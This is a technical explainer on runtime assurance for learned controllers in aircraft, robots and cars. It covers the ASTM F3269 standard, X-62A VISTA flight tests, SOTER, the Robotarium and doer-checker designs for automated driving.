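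In these designs, the complex function must still meet level C, whereas F3269 does not require it to meet any level. Some learned functions may be able to meet level C, as Christensen and colleagues found. For those functions, designers could combine F3269's architecture with a conventional allocation of levels and avoid the dispute over unassured functions. Brat and Pai leave a detailed comparison with ARP4754 and ARP4761 to future work.

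### What the regulators have accepted

An ASTM standard gains legal weight when a regulator accepts it as a means of compliance, a way to show that a product meets a regulation. For example, the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* accepted a different ASTM standard, F3586-22, with some additions, as one way to meet the agency's rule on identifying drones remotely. The 2017 edition of F3269 included the expectation that it would also become an acceptable means of compliance, but the FAA does not appear to have published an acceptance of it.

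The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats runtime assurance as a subject for research and does not mention F3269. The FAA wants answers to three questions about such systems:

- Did the designers build the model that evaluates the primary system correctly?
- If the secondary system can guarantee safe performance, why is it not the primary?
- How confident can the FAA be in that guarantee?

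In most designs, the answer to the second question is that the backup cannot do the primary's job. The other two questions are harder, and F3269 addresses them only in part. It requires designers to assure the monitor and the recovery functions, but it includes no method for estimating how often an assured monitor would miss a dangerous command.

FAA staff helped write the standard. Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist, co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan and colleagues and contributed an example to the standard's appendices. In the example, a learning autopilot has an assured recovery function and a human pilot as a second backup. This shows interest within the agency but does not amount to FAA acceptance.

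An applicant could still propose F3269 for a single project, because the FAA currently sets criteria for AI systems in issue papers written for each project. It is unclear whether any approval has relied on the standard in this way.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has built its machine learning guidance around explainability and "learning assurance", which concerns how developers train and check a model. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, the framework also includes a part for reducing the remaining risk if developers cannot fully meet those objectives. A monitor and backup would fit there, but EASA does not appear to have endorsed F3269 for this purpose. EASA's approach starts from evidence about the learned function, which F3269 does not require.

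*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, assessed runtime assurance along with other methods. It still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

### Limits and criticisms

ASTM says the standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, or operation outside the calculated coverage. ASTM wrote it with a single RTA system in mind and allows several on one aircraft only if they do not compete to supply the same output. ASTM also warns that some uses may not fit the architecture or may need extra parts.

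A more serious weakness is that no numbered requirement calls for the monitor and recovery functions to be independent of the complex function. ASTM recommends partitioning and allows monitors to use dissimilar methods, but requires neither. Brat and Pai would require the monitor and backup to keep working under conditions that disable the primary system. Without such a rule, a frozen sensor or a power fault could disable all three together. A safety assessment under ARP4761 should find these shared causes if the engineers look for them.

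The standard also assumes that designers can build a monitor simple enough to assure. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible for machine learning. A monitor can easily check that an output lies within a permitted range, but an output within that range can still be unsafe in context. For example, if a network wrongly reports that a runway is clear, a range check will not catch the error. Designers can add more monitoring to catch such errors, but each addition makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify.

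F3269 allows a person to act as a recovery function, and every recovery function must be assured. But the appendix on ground collision avoidance classes the pilot as unassured, because a licence does not fully account for the ways people fail. The numbered requirements do not specify what evidence would make the same pilot an assured backup.

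## How has runtime assurance been used when AI flies the aircraft?

Learned controllers have flown a fighter jet, planned routes around other aircraft and steered an aircraft along a taxiway, each time with a safeguard that could override them. These safeguards have varied widely. On the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots, they have mainly been automatic limits dating from the 1990s and a human safety pilot. The X-62A has also flown with a formal RTA system, which had a calculated safe set and a backup manoeuvre, but a person was the primary controller. The clearest tests of formal RTA with neural networks come from taxiing and collision avoidance, and the published results include few numbers.

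### Four kinds of protection on one jet

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 with extra computers that can make it handle like other aircraft. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* reports that the experimental software runs alongside the original flight control computer. Engineers can therefore disconnect an AI agent and still have a working F-16.

Reports about the aircraft often run together four kinds of protection that work differently.

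| Protection | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety trips | Disconnect the experimental controller near a preset limit | Good sensors, well-chosen limits and a pilot to take over |
| Safety pilot | Disconnects the controller when the pilot sees a danger | Attention and reaction time |
| Test rules | Restrict what the flight may attempt | Planning and discipline |
| Formal RTA | Overrides a command if the backup could not recover afterwards | An accurate model and a proven backup |

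The safety trips monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Older slides from the USAF Test Pilot School, *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, list load-factor limits of +6.8 and −2.44 g, slightly tighter than an ordinary F-16's.

Like a Simplex architecture, a safety trip has a monitor, a switch and a backup, but the automatic part of the backup only steadies the aircraft, and a person has to do the rest. Limits on single quantities also cannot detect every danger. A jet flying level at moderate speed may satisfy every limit on g, speed and angle of attack while heading straight for another aircraft.

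This arrangement lets engineers test software they do not yet trust. In Prince's *The AI Test Force*, James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, says that even "very low-maturity" software never really puts the aircraft or crew at risk.

### The dogfights of 2022 and 2023

AI agents flew the X-62A in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to AFRL. The laboratory's own agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while agents from the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, flew close-range dogfights against simulated opponents. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) names four teams that supplied agents and reports no major problems, but some differences between the live flights and the simulations. Such differences also matter for a protective layer that predicts the aircraft's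 motion with a similar model.

In 2023 the agents fought real F-16s flown by human pilots. The test team began with defensive manoeuvres and only later allowed nose-to-nose attacks. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they had been on a collision course, they would have met in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who waited until then to judge whether the AI was making a mistake would have had almost no time to act, so the test rules on how the aircraft could approach each other had to provide much of the protection.

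The safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently, but Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The dogfights therefore did not test whether a pilot could rescue the aircraft from an AI agent's mistake. Kohler gives no figure for how often the automatic trips engaged.

The programme did demonstrate one practical advantage of separating the protection from the controller, which is that engineers can change the controller and keep the core protection. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to The Air Current, the core system of safety trips had stayed the same when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft for machine learning. Sha first designed Simplex for this kind of software change.

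Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat in May 2024. His flight is a sign of the Air Force's confidence in the arrangement, but a single flight adds little evidence about its reliability.

### Intercepting a real aircraft

*Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Lockheed Martin had also tested an AI agent for evading missiles on the X-62A. Two test programmes followed in April. In the first, HAVE HEAT, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the jet towards a T-38 trainer. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data.

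A protective layer needs the T-38's position to keep a safe distance from the jet. The public accounts do not establish whether the layer had a source for that position other than the infrared sensor the agent was using.

The second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to runtime assurance. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that it tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users. These rules could be formal runtime assurance, a simple range check or something in between. Kohler does not describe the limits or the response to a breach, and does not say how many interventions there were in either programme.

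The X-62 VISTA still flew with people on board. A photo caption in Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* names a research director and a squadron commander leaving for a HAVE HEAT flight.

### Formal runtime assurance with a human at the controls

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of formal RTA on the X-62A. It describes Guardrails, a system the team tested in 14 scenarios over five flights in September 2024. They designed it to supervise either a person or an AI agent, but the primary controller in these flights was a human pilot, who was told to try to break the limits.

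Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's present state. It then finds the smallest safety margin h along the simulated path, including its endpoint. The command it sends is a mixture of the pilot's command and the backup's, in which the backup has the weight

λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

The constant β determines how early the backup gains influence. If β is 1, the backup's weight is 5 per cent at a margin of 3, about 50 per cent at 0.7 and 100 per cent at zero. As in AutoSafe, the blended design described earlier, the guarantee holds because the backup has full control at the boundary. Unlike most filters built from a backup path, Guardrails doesn't require derivatives of that path, which makes it practical for a model with eight state variables.

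The turn was a suitable backup because the geofence was a straight line, and an aircraft flying level and directly away from it will never cross it. Inside a closed area, the aircraft would eventually reach the opposite side, so the backup would have to end differently, such as in a loiter circle.

Singletary and colleagues tested the limits separately and in combination:

- **Height.** The pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and descend below 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the two.
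- **Geofence.** Guardrails turned the jet parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried to roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but Guardrails kept the jet from crossing it.
- **Load factor.** Guardrails limited the requested load to between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load went beyond these limits by fractions of a g.
- **All three together.** The pilot repeatedly attacked the limits during a ten-minute run. Guardrails enforced the fence and the minimum height, again with small overshoots in load.

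In one of the combined tests, the jet banked to 75 degrees near the geofence. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, so the jet was also close to the 4 g limit.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, but under ASTM F3269 the overshoots would count as failures if 4 g were one of the predefined bounds. They happened because Guardrails limited the command rather than the load itself, and the real actuators responded in a more complicated way than in the model. A slightly lower command limit would have left room for this error.

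The flights revealed two other weaknesses. Near the height limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more weight would have reduced the motion, but the team chose to preserve the pilot's authority. In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control or protect speed, so an aircraft could stay within every tested limit and still become dangerously slow.

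*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* describes a simulation of formal RTA in which a neural network flies the X-62A towards another aircraft and the RTA system has to prevent a collision. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another while RTA prevented collisions and enforced a geofence. The limits would leave enough space for a safety pilot to recover the aircraft if the RTA system failed. The paper analyses the hazards of such a test but does not report a flight.

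### A neural network that steers along the runway

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a taxiing system that Collins Aerospace built on a Boeing autonomy platform, using the 2017 edition of F3269. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images, and the steering follows that estimate. The protective layer has to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it needlessly. It works in four steps:

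1. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network. One uses GPS, one uses conventional image processing and one uses inertial sensors.
2. A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence.
3. A contingency manager predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked.
4. Depending on the prediction, it commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt.

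The inertial monitor is the last resort because its errors grow quickly. It calculates position by adding up measured accelerations, so a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The system therefore resets the inertial estimate from GPS or the camera whenever it can.

The slow command is a useful addition to the usual choice between the primary controller and a full stop. For example, an aircraft heading 5 degrees away from the centreline and braking at 2 metres per second squared drifts 2.2 metres sideways before it stops from 10 metres per second, but only about half a metre from 5 metres per second. Slowing down also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, and it avoids stopping the aircraft on a runway, where standstill is a poor backup set. A fourth monitor checks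 whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps determine when to resume normal speed.

To test the layer, Cofer's team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides don't include the number of runs, missed dangers or needless stops.

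The team generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code was correct. These proofs cover the logic, but not the accuracy of the GPS signal or the image processing. Cofer, like Fenn and colleagues, doubts that engineers can always build a monitor simple enough to verify. They could in this case because GPS provides a simple second measurement of the same distance.

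### A neural network that avoids other aircraft

A later project applied the same approach to flight. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a Boeing planner that steers around one other aircraft and then returns to the original route. In less than 60 milliseconds, its network produces a route of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, which the existing autopilot follows. A monitor can therefore inspect the whole plan before the aircraft acts on it, as in Black-Box Simplex.

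The planner learned in a simplified simulation that limited turns to 3 degrees per second. The real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, could turn at 5 degrees per second, which left some margin for differences between the simulation and the aircraft. The planner succeeded in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Osipychev and colleagues consider a 2 per cent failure rate too high for the planner to work without an assurance monitor. They demonstrated the system on a Caravan in Washington State in 2021.

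*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a protective layer that runs a conventional backup planner alongside the network. The layer predicts the paths of other aircraft and the path its own aircraft would take under each plan, checks whether they would stay far enough apart, and selects a plan. The demonstrations included encounters from several directions, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. Cofer does not say how many encounters there were or how often the system chose the backup plan.

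Choosing between two plans helps only if at least one of them is safe. In most of the planner's simulated failures, the other aircraft started so close that probably no backup planner could have avoided a conflict. Preventing those failures would require detecting the other aircraft sooner, which depends on the sensors rather than the switch. The layer also has to predict what the other aircraft will do, and Osipychev and colleagues designed it to assume that the aircraft would hold its course.

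Cofer reports that he, Liu and Osipychev found a different kind of problem when they analysed the network with Marabou, a formal verification tool that proves properties of neural networks. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. Engineers who know about such a flaw in advance can test the switch in that specific case.

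### Unmanned aircraft

NASA has applied similar principles to small drones. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) presents an onboard system that assesses risks during flight. Ancel (2024) describes later flight tests in which the protective software ran independently of an unassured autopilot. The software could start a contingency manoeuvre itself or leave the decision to a pilot.

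NASA's ICAROUS is open-source software for the same purpose. It runs alongside a drone's autopilot, watches for geofences and other aircraft, and works out a manoeuvre when the drone is about to break a limit. NASA researchers have formally verified some of its core algorithms. In principle, both systems can protect a drone from a learned controller, but the unassured autopilot may be conventional software. Flights with a conventional autopilot test the monitor and the manoeuvre, but they do not measure how often a neural network would need them.

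AFRL researchers have used trained neural networks to fly small drones directly, with runtime assurance. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), the drones stand in for spacecraft on an inspection task. This exposes the controllers to real disturbances at little risk, although drones, unlike spacecraft, move through air.

Much less is public about collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. In October 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s Talon Blue Conducts First Autonomous Flight* (Daleo, 2026) reported that one candidate, the YFQ-48A, had taxied, taken off, manoeuvred and landed autonomously. This kind of autonomy does not require a learned controller, and the announcement did not explain what would happen if the software failed.

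According to AviationPros' *Newest GS-ASI Autonomous Jet Demo Includes Successful Simulated Shoot-Down*, the MQ-20, an uncrewed jet from General Atomics, switched from government software to Shield AI's Hivemind during a test flight without losing stability. This weakly suggests that the software that stabilizes the aircraft is separate from the software that flies the mission. However, this was a planned change between two working programs, whereas a safety switch has to work at an unplanned moment, after the mission software may already have put the aircraft in danger.

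### How much the flights can establish

These tests show that engineers can connect a learned controller to a real aircraft so that something else can take control, and that formal RTA can restrain a determined pilot in a fighter jet. The published tests include too few takeovers to establish how reliably a protective layer would rescue an aircraft from a learned controller.

If Guardrails' 14 scenarios were a random sample of those it might face, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even if all 21 flights of the dogfighting programme had included a dogfight, never using the safety switch would be compatible with needing it in up to 13 per cent of flights, at the same confidence level. As in the Auto GCAS tests, the testers chose the conditions, so the rates in service could be higher than these limits.

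The kind of error matters as well as the number. Engineers planned the errors produced by a test pilot trying to breach a geofence and by a network trained on the wrong time of day, but a learned controller may fail in ways they did not plan. It might, for example, reach a combination of speed, bank and height that satisfies every limit but still leads to danger. The speed losses during the Guardrails flights are a mild example of a hazard the limits did not cover.

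Safety pilots make these tests acceptable, but they also make the results harder to apply to uncrewed aircraft. A cautious pilot may take over before the automatic layer has to act, which would hide that layer's weaknesses. The X-62A's safety trips also only have to hand a stable aircraft to a person. A combat drone that loses its radio link has no pilot to take over, so its backup has to keep it flying, avoid terrain and traffic, and eventually land.

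## How is runtime assurance built into robot software?

Engineers can put one safety layer between a robot's software and its motors, or give each unverified software module its own monitor and backup. They have this choice because a robot's primary controller is often several programs that exchange messages. A perception module estimates where things are, a planner turns a task into a list of waypoints, and a motion module turns the next waypoint into motor commands.

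A single layer at the end of the software pipeline is easier to verify, but it can only block a bad plan. If the planner places a waypoint inside a building, the layer will keep the drone outside the wall but won't find another route. A backup planner could find one, but engineers would then have to show that several protections work together.

### A monitor and a backup for each module

In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) present a programming framework for protecting modules separately. In their example, a drone patrolling a city must avoid obstacles and land before its battery runs out. They split obstacle avoidance into two requirements: the planner must produce obstacle-free routes, and the motion module must follow them closely enough. Each of these three requirements gets its own RTA module.

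| RTA module | Primary controller | Backup controller | The backup takes over when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Third-party route planner | Trusted planner | The route would hit an obstacle |
| Motion | The autopilot's own controller | Controller designed with a reachability tool | The drone could soon hit an obstacle |
| Battery | Passes the route on unchanged | Planner that lands the drone | The charge could soon be too low for landing |

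Each backup replaces the output of its own module, so the planner's backup produces a route and the motion module's backup produces motor commands. Desai and colleagues include no backup for perception and instead assume that the drone's estimate of its own state is accurate within known bounds.

Suppose landing from the drone's maximum height takes 10 per cent of the charge, and the drone could use at most 2 per cent during the monitor's look-ahead. Under the battery rule, the backup then takes over below 12 per cent. It gives control back only above 85 per cent, after the drone has recharged.

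### What the programmer has to establish

SOTER runs every program on a fixed timetable, and each monitor runs once every Δ seconds. A monitor switches to the backup if any sequence of commands could take the machine out of its safe set within 2Δ. It returns control once the machine is in a smaller set, which Desai and colleagues call "safer". The look-ahead is 2Δ because it covers one Δ for the monitor's next check and another for the backup's first command.

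The probe step described earlier tests only the command that the primary controller has proposed. SOTER's monitor doesn't need to see that command, but it has to be more cautious because it allows for the worst one. For each module, the programmer must establish that:

1. the monitor runs every Δ seconds, and both controllers run at least that often;
2. both controllers write to the same outputs;
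3. the backup keeps the machine in the safe set from every state in that set;
4. the backup eventually brings the machine into the safer set and holds it there for at least Δ;
5. no sequence of commands can take the machine from the safer set out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The safety proof does not need the fourth condition, which ensures that the primary controller regains control. SOTER relies on other tools to prove the last three conditions.

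In the wall example, suppose the vehicle starts at rest 1.75 metres away, the primary controller always accelerates fully and Δ is 0.1 seconds. SOTER's monitor switches to the backup at 1.2 seconds, 0.1 seconds earlier than the probe step. If the backup brakes immediately, the vehicle stops 31 centimetres from the wall. If the backup starts braking 0.1 seconds later, which the conditions allow, the vehicle stops 6 centimetres away. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it hits the wall at 0.65 metres per second.

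The third condition is easy to get wrong. Desai and colleagues describe the safe set for the drone's motion module as the region outside all obstacles. That region is only a constraint set, and it includes states from which no backup could prevent a collision. The condition can hold only if the safe set also limits the drone's speed near obstacles.

Their rule for returning control also allows chattering. In the drone tests, the safer set had the same boundary as the takeover test, so the primary controller was guaranteed only one Δ in control before the next takeover.

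### Why separate proofs can combine

The proof for each module assumes that the rest of the software may do anything, so adding other modules can only narrow the range of behavior the proof already covers. Desai and colleagues therefore prove that if every module meets its conditions and no two modules write to the same output, all the safety requirements hold at the same time.

The drawback is that each backup has to work regardless of what the other modules do. The battery backup cannot strictly meet this requirement, because it relies on the motion module to carry out its landing route. That module may leave the route to avoid an obstacle and use more charge than the battery monitor allowed for. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a switch in one module may require a switch in another, and leave this coordination to future work.

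### 104 hours of simulated flight

The drone completed a short test course in 10 seconds with the primary motion controller alone, but that controller sometimes caused collisions. The drone took 14 seconds with the runtime assurance (RTA) module and 24 seconds with the backup controller alone.

Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of patrols, about 1,500 kilometres of flight. They counted 109 takeovers that avoided a potential failure, and the primary controllers flew the drone more than 96 per cent of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly but the computer had not run the backup in time. If the 109 takeovers do not include the crashes, roughly one takeover in four failed.

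These crashes are consistent with the proof, because the software did not meet the first condition. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when a program runs, would prevent such crashes. They also flew a real drone, but their figures come from a simulation in which the obstacles were fixed and known in advance.

### Message queues instead of a timetable

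Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that connects separate programs through messages. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) adapted the SOTER framework to ROS. Each module takes messages from a queue and responds when it reaches them, rather than running on a timetable.

Before each step of a route, the software queries a monitor to check whether any of the next few waypoints is dangerous. The look-ahead is therefore set in waypoints rather than seconds. If waypoints are a metre apart, looking two ahead gives four seconds' warning at 0.5 metres per second, but only one second at 2 metres per second. Message queuing delays reduce the warning further. Shivakumar and colleagues describe the monitor's responses as nearly instantaneous but give no upper limit on the delay, so the original timing proof does not apply.

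*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) enlarges a monitor's precomputed unsafe region to include every state that could enter it within one control step. This corrects for a fixed interval between updates, but not for a message that arrives arbitrarily late.

Shivakumar and colleagues also simulated two wheeled robots with monitors for collisions, a geofence and low battery. Each monitor could trigger a different backup in the same module, so the designers ranked them by hand, with collisions first and the battery last. The collision backup makes one robot wait until the other has reached its destination. A wheeled robot with a low battery can safely wait, but a drone with the same ranking might run out of charge in the air. These simulations demonstrate the software but don't include counts of takeovers or failures.

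Another module can also break a monitor's assumptions. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a robot that stayed within its planned limit of 0.9 metres from its path. On a square track, the sharp corners created situations that the safety analysis had not covered. The robot still met its limit there, but the proof did not guarantee this. A planner that feeds such a monitor should therefore produce only paths within the range that engineers analysed.

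*Safe-ROS* (2025) takes a more limited approach, adding one formally verified safety function that stops a nuclear inspection robot when it gets too close to an obstacle. The verification covers only this function, not the whole system.

### The Robotarium: strangers' code on shared robots

The Robotarium, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lets researchers elsewhere upload programs and run them on a group of small wheeled robots. The uploaded program is the primary controller, so that controller may be buggy or even malicious. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes two protections. The server first simulates each program 50 times with random errors and adds up the energy that the robots lose in collisions. During the real run, a barrier filter adjusts the commands to keep the robots apart.

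In the 2016 design, users could bypass the filter if their program did well enough in simulation, which left their robots with only statistical protection. The filter comes with a proof, but only for a model in which a robot can move immediately in any direction. The real robots have to turn first, and they were measured turning at only 46 per cent of the rate in the basic model. After the designers corrected the simulator, simulated and real paths differed by 5 millimetres on average in one test. The safety distance on the real robots has to be large enough to cover such differences.

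The filter also has to finish its calculation on time. With 100 robots, it must keep 4,950 pairs apart, and one central calculation took 78 milliseconds, too slow for the required 30 updates per second. Pickem and colleagues estimated that the calculation would take 5.4 milliseconds if each robot considered only its neighbours.

The laboratory opened to the public in August 2017. In his talk *Robotarium*, Magnus Egerstedt (2020), who developed the laboratory, recalled that early users broke many robots, often through collisions, and that barrier filters solved much of the problem. The 2016 design already had the filter on by default, so it is unclear what protection the broken robots had. By 2020, about 1,200 people had registered, and outside groups had published more than 100 papers using the robots.

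A later paper, also called *The Robotarium*, reports on a year of autonomous operation in which about 26 of 3,402 experiments (0.76 per cent) had failures that a person had to fix. That rate is low for code written by strangers, but it covers failures of every kind and does not measure how often the filter prevented a collision.

The filter can also prevent robots from completing their task. *Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (2025) describes learned controllers that played pursuit and evasion under the Robotarium's rules. One game ended because the filters kept all the robots from getting past each other in a tight space.

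### Choosing a safer target for a learned controller

Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation*, put their safety layer between a conventional planner and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network flies a drone to whatever target it receives. Their software, RusTReach, changes the target instead of overriding the network's commands:

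1. It picks five candidate targets on the line between two waypoints, up to 5 metres behind and ahead of the drone.
2. Starting with the one nearest the next waypoint, it predicts where the network would take the drone over the next second, and encloses the predicted states in boxes.
3. It sends the network the first target for which the boxes avoid every obstacle.
4. If no target passes, it classes the state as irrecoverable and calls for outside intervention.

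The table shows results from 1,000 simulated flights for each combination of method and obstacle type. Failures include collisions, running out of time and finding no safe target.

| Method | Failures, fixed obstacles | Average time | Failures, moving obstacles | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network follows the waypoints | 33.8% | 13.5 s | 57.0% | 12.9 s |
| Monitor based on a learned Lyapunov function | 0.4% | 30.5 s | 16.3% | 40.2 s |
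| RusTReach | 0.0% | 18.0 s | 6.6% | 19.7 s |

RusTReach ran on a small embedded computer and never missed its deadline of a tenth of a second, but it has not been proved safe. To save time, it computes the network's command only at the centre of each box, so the boxes may not contain everything the drone could do. The drone may also be unable to stop safely after a safe second of flight. The evidence for safety is statistical. RusTReach had no failures in 1,000 simulated flights, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent in the same conditions, at 95 per cent confidence.

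*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), an earlier paper from the same line of research, used a conventional Simplex switch on a one-tenth-scale car running ROS. The developers chose not to verify the backup controller, so that system has no complete proof either.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use a more rigorous prediction for a small wheeled robot with a neural steering controller. Their tool, POLAR-Express, calculates which states the robot could reach under the network, and the system switches to obstacle avoidance when necessary. Potteiger and colleagues consider the tool too demanding for real-time use. It may be too slow for their drone, which has 12 state variables, but fast enough for a wheeled robot, which needs far fewer. A proof for the whole robot would also require a verified avoidance controller.

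### Language-model planners and vision-language-action models

Some robots use a language model to plan tasks, or a vision-language-action model to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Zheng and colleagues propose using such models to help build an explicit description of the scene, such as which objects are present and where, instead of letting them control the robot directly. Conventional software then uses that description to plan, and a Simplex layer at the lowest level can switch to a verified backup controller.

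Zheng and colleagues describe a design in which every message from a neural network would come with a contract. The contract includes the units, how long the information stays valid, how uncertain it is and the conditions under which it should be reliable. If the network cannot meet the contract, it has to report "unknown" instead of a guess. A monitor could then slow the robot down or treat an unidentified object as an obstacle.

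The proposal is an untested research agenda, and a contract may offer only a statistical guarantee. If a network's position estimate is within its stated error in 99 per cent of images, even a monitor with a perfect proof would receive a position outside that error in one image in a hundred.

A vision-language-action model that outputs movements directly is harder to monitor because there may be no plan or scene description to inspect. A filter on the arm's speed and position could stop it from hitting a shelf, but not from pouring bleach into a drinking glass. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) identifies this as a central difficulty for such filters, because keeping a person safe may depend on distance, force, temperature and what the robot is carrying, all at once.

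### When robots have to touch things, or cannot simply stop

A filter that keeps robots apart does not help with an arm that has to pick up a cup, so engineers have to limit the arm's force instead. The right limit depends on the object, and the monitor may lack the information to apply it. Gao and colleagues point out that a camera image can show an object's shape without revealing its mass or friction, and that a closed gripper does not guarantee a secure hold.

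Stopping is a poor backup for some of these tasks. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* warns that a robot may spill a hot drink if it brakes abruptly, hurt someone if it drops an object, or lose its balance if it freezes. The load can also change the safe set. Steady braking at 2 metres per second squared raises the liquid at the front of an 8-centimetre-wide mug by about 8 millimetres, even without sloshing, so a mug filled to within 5 millimetres of the rim spills. Halving the braking prevents the spill, but a robot moving at 1 metre per second then needs 50 centimetres to stop instead of 25. The monitor therefore has to intervene earlier when the robot is carrying a full mug.

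For a walking robot, the backup may have to be another step. The simplest model of walking treats the robot as an inverted pendulum whose centre of mass stays at a constant height z. To come to rest from speed v with a single step, the robot has to place its foot a distance of

v·√(z/g)

ahead of its centre of mass. With z at 0.9 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, that is about 30 centimetres. If the robot freezes its joints before taking that step, it falls forwards. Standing still can serve as the backup set, but the backup controller needs enough time and a firm foothold to reach it.

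## How do automated cars check and replace a driving plan?

An automated car can pass every plan from its main driving software to a simpler checker, which accepts or rejects the plan before the car acts on it. Engineers call this a doer-checker design. The doer is the primary controller, which plans a trajectory for the next few seconds, and the checker is the safety monitor. The car also needs a second plan that is safe to follow, because it is still moving when the checker rejects the first.

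The US patent *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes such a design. The design allows the planner to fail in any way, even maliciously, and relies on the checkers to keep the car safe.

### Why checking is easier than planning

With ten steering choices at each of ten steps, a planner has ten billion possible paths to search. The checker tests only the path the planner has chosen. In the patent, the checker lays this path over a grid map of the road, simulates the car driving along it, and rejects it if the car would enter a blocked cell.

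A checker can also enforce safe distances from other vehicles. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a well-known set of such rules, requires a following car to keep a distance of at least

v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max).

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at a rate a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than b_max. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 29 metres.

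Simple rules like these make the checker stricter than the planner. A checker that requires half a metre of clearance on each side of a car 1.9 metres wide will reject a plan to drive through an alley 2.8 metres wide, although the car would fit.

### Dividing the work under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Engineers may split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. One permitted split applies ASIL D in full to one part and only ordinary quality management to the other, so a doer-checker design can apply the strict requirement to the checker and the ordinary one to the planner. Koopman and colleagues expect that developing a checker to a high integrity level will usually take far less work than developing a planner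 to that level.

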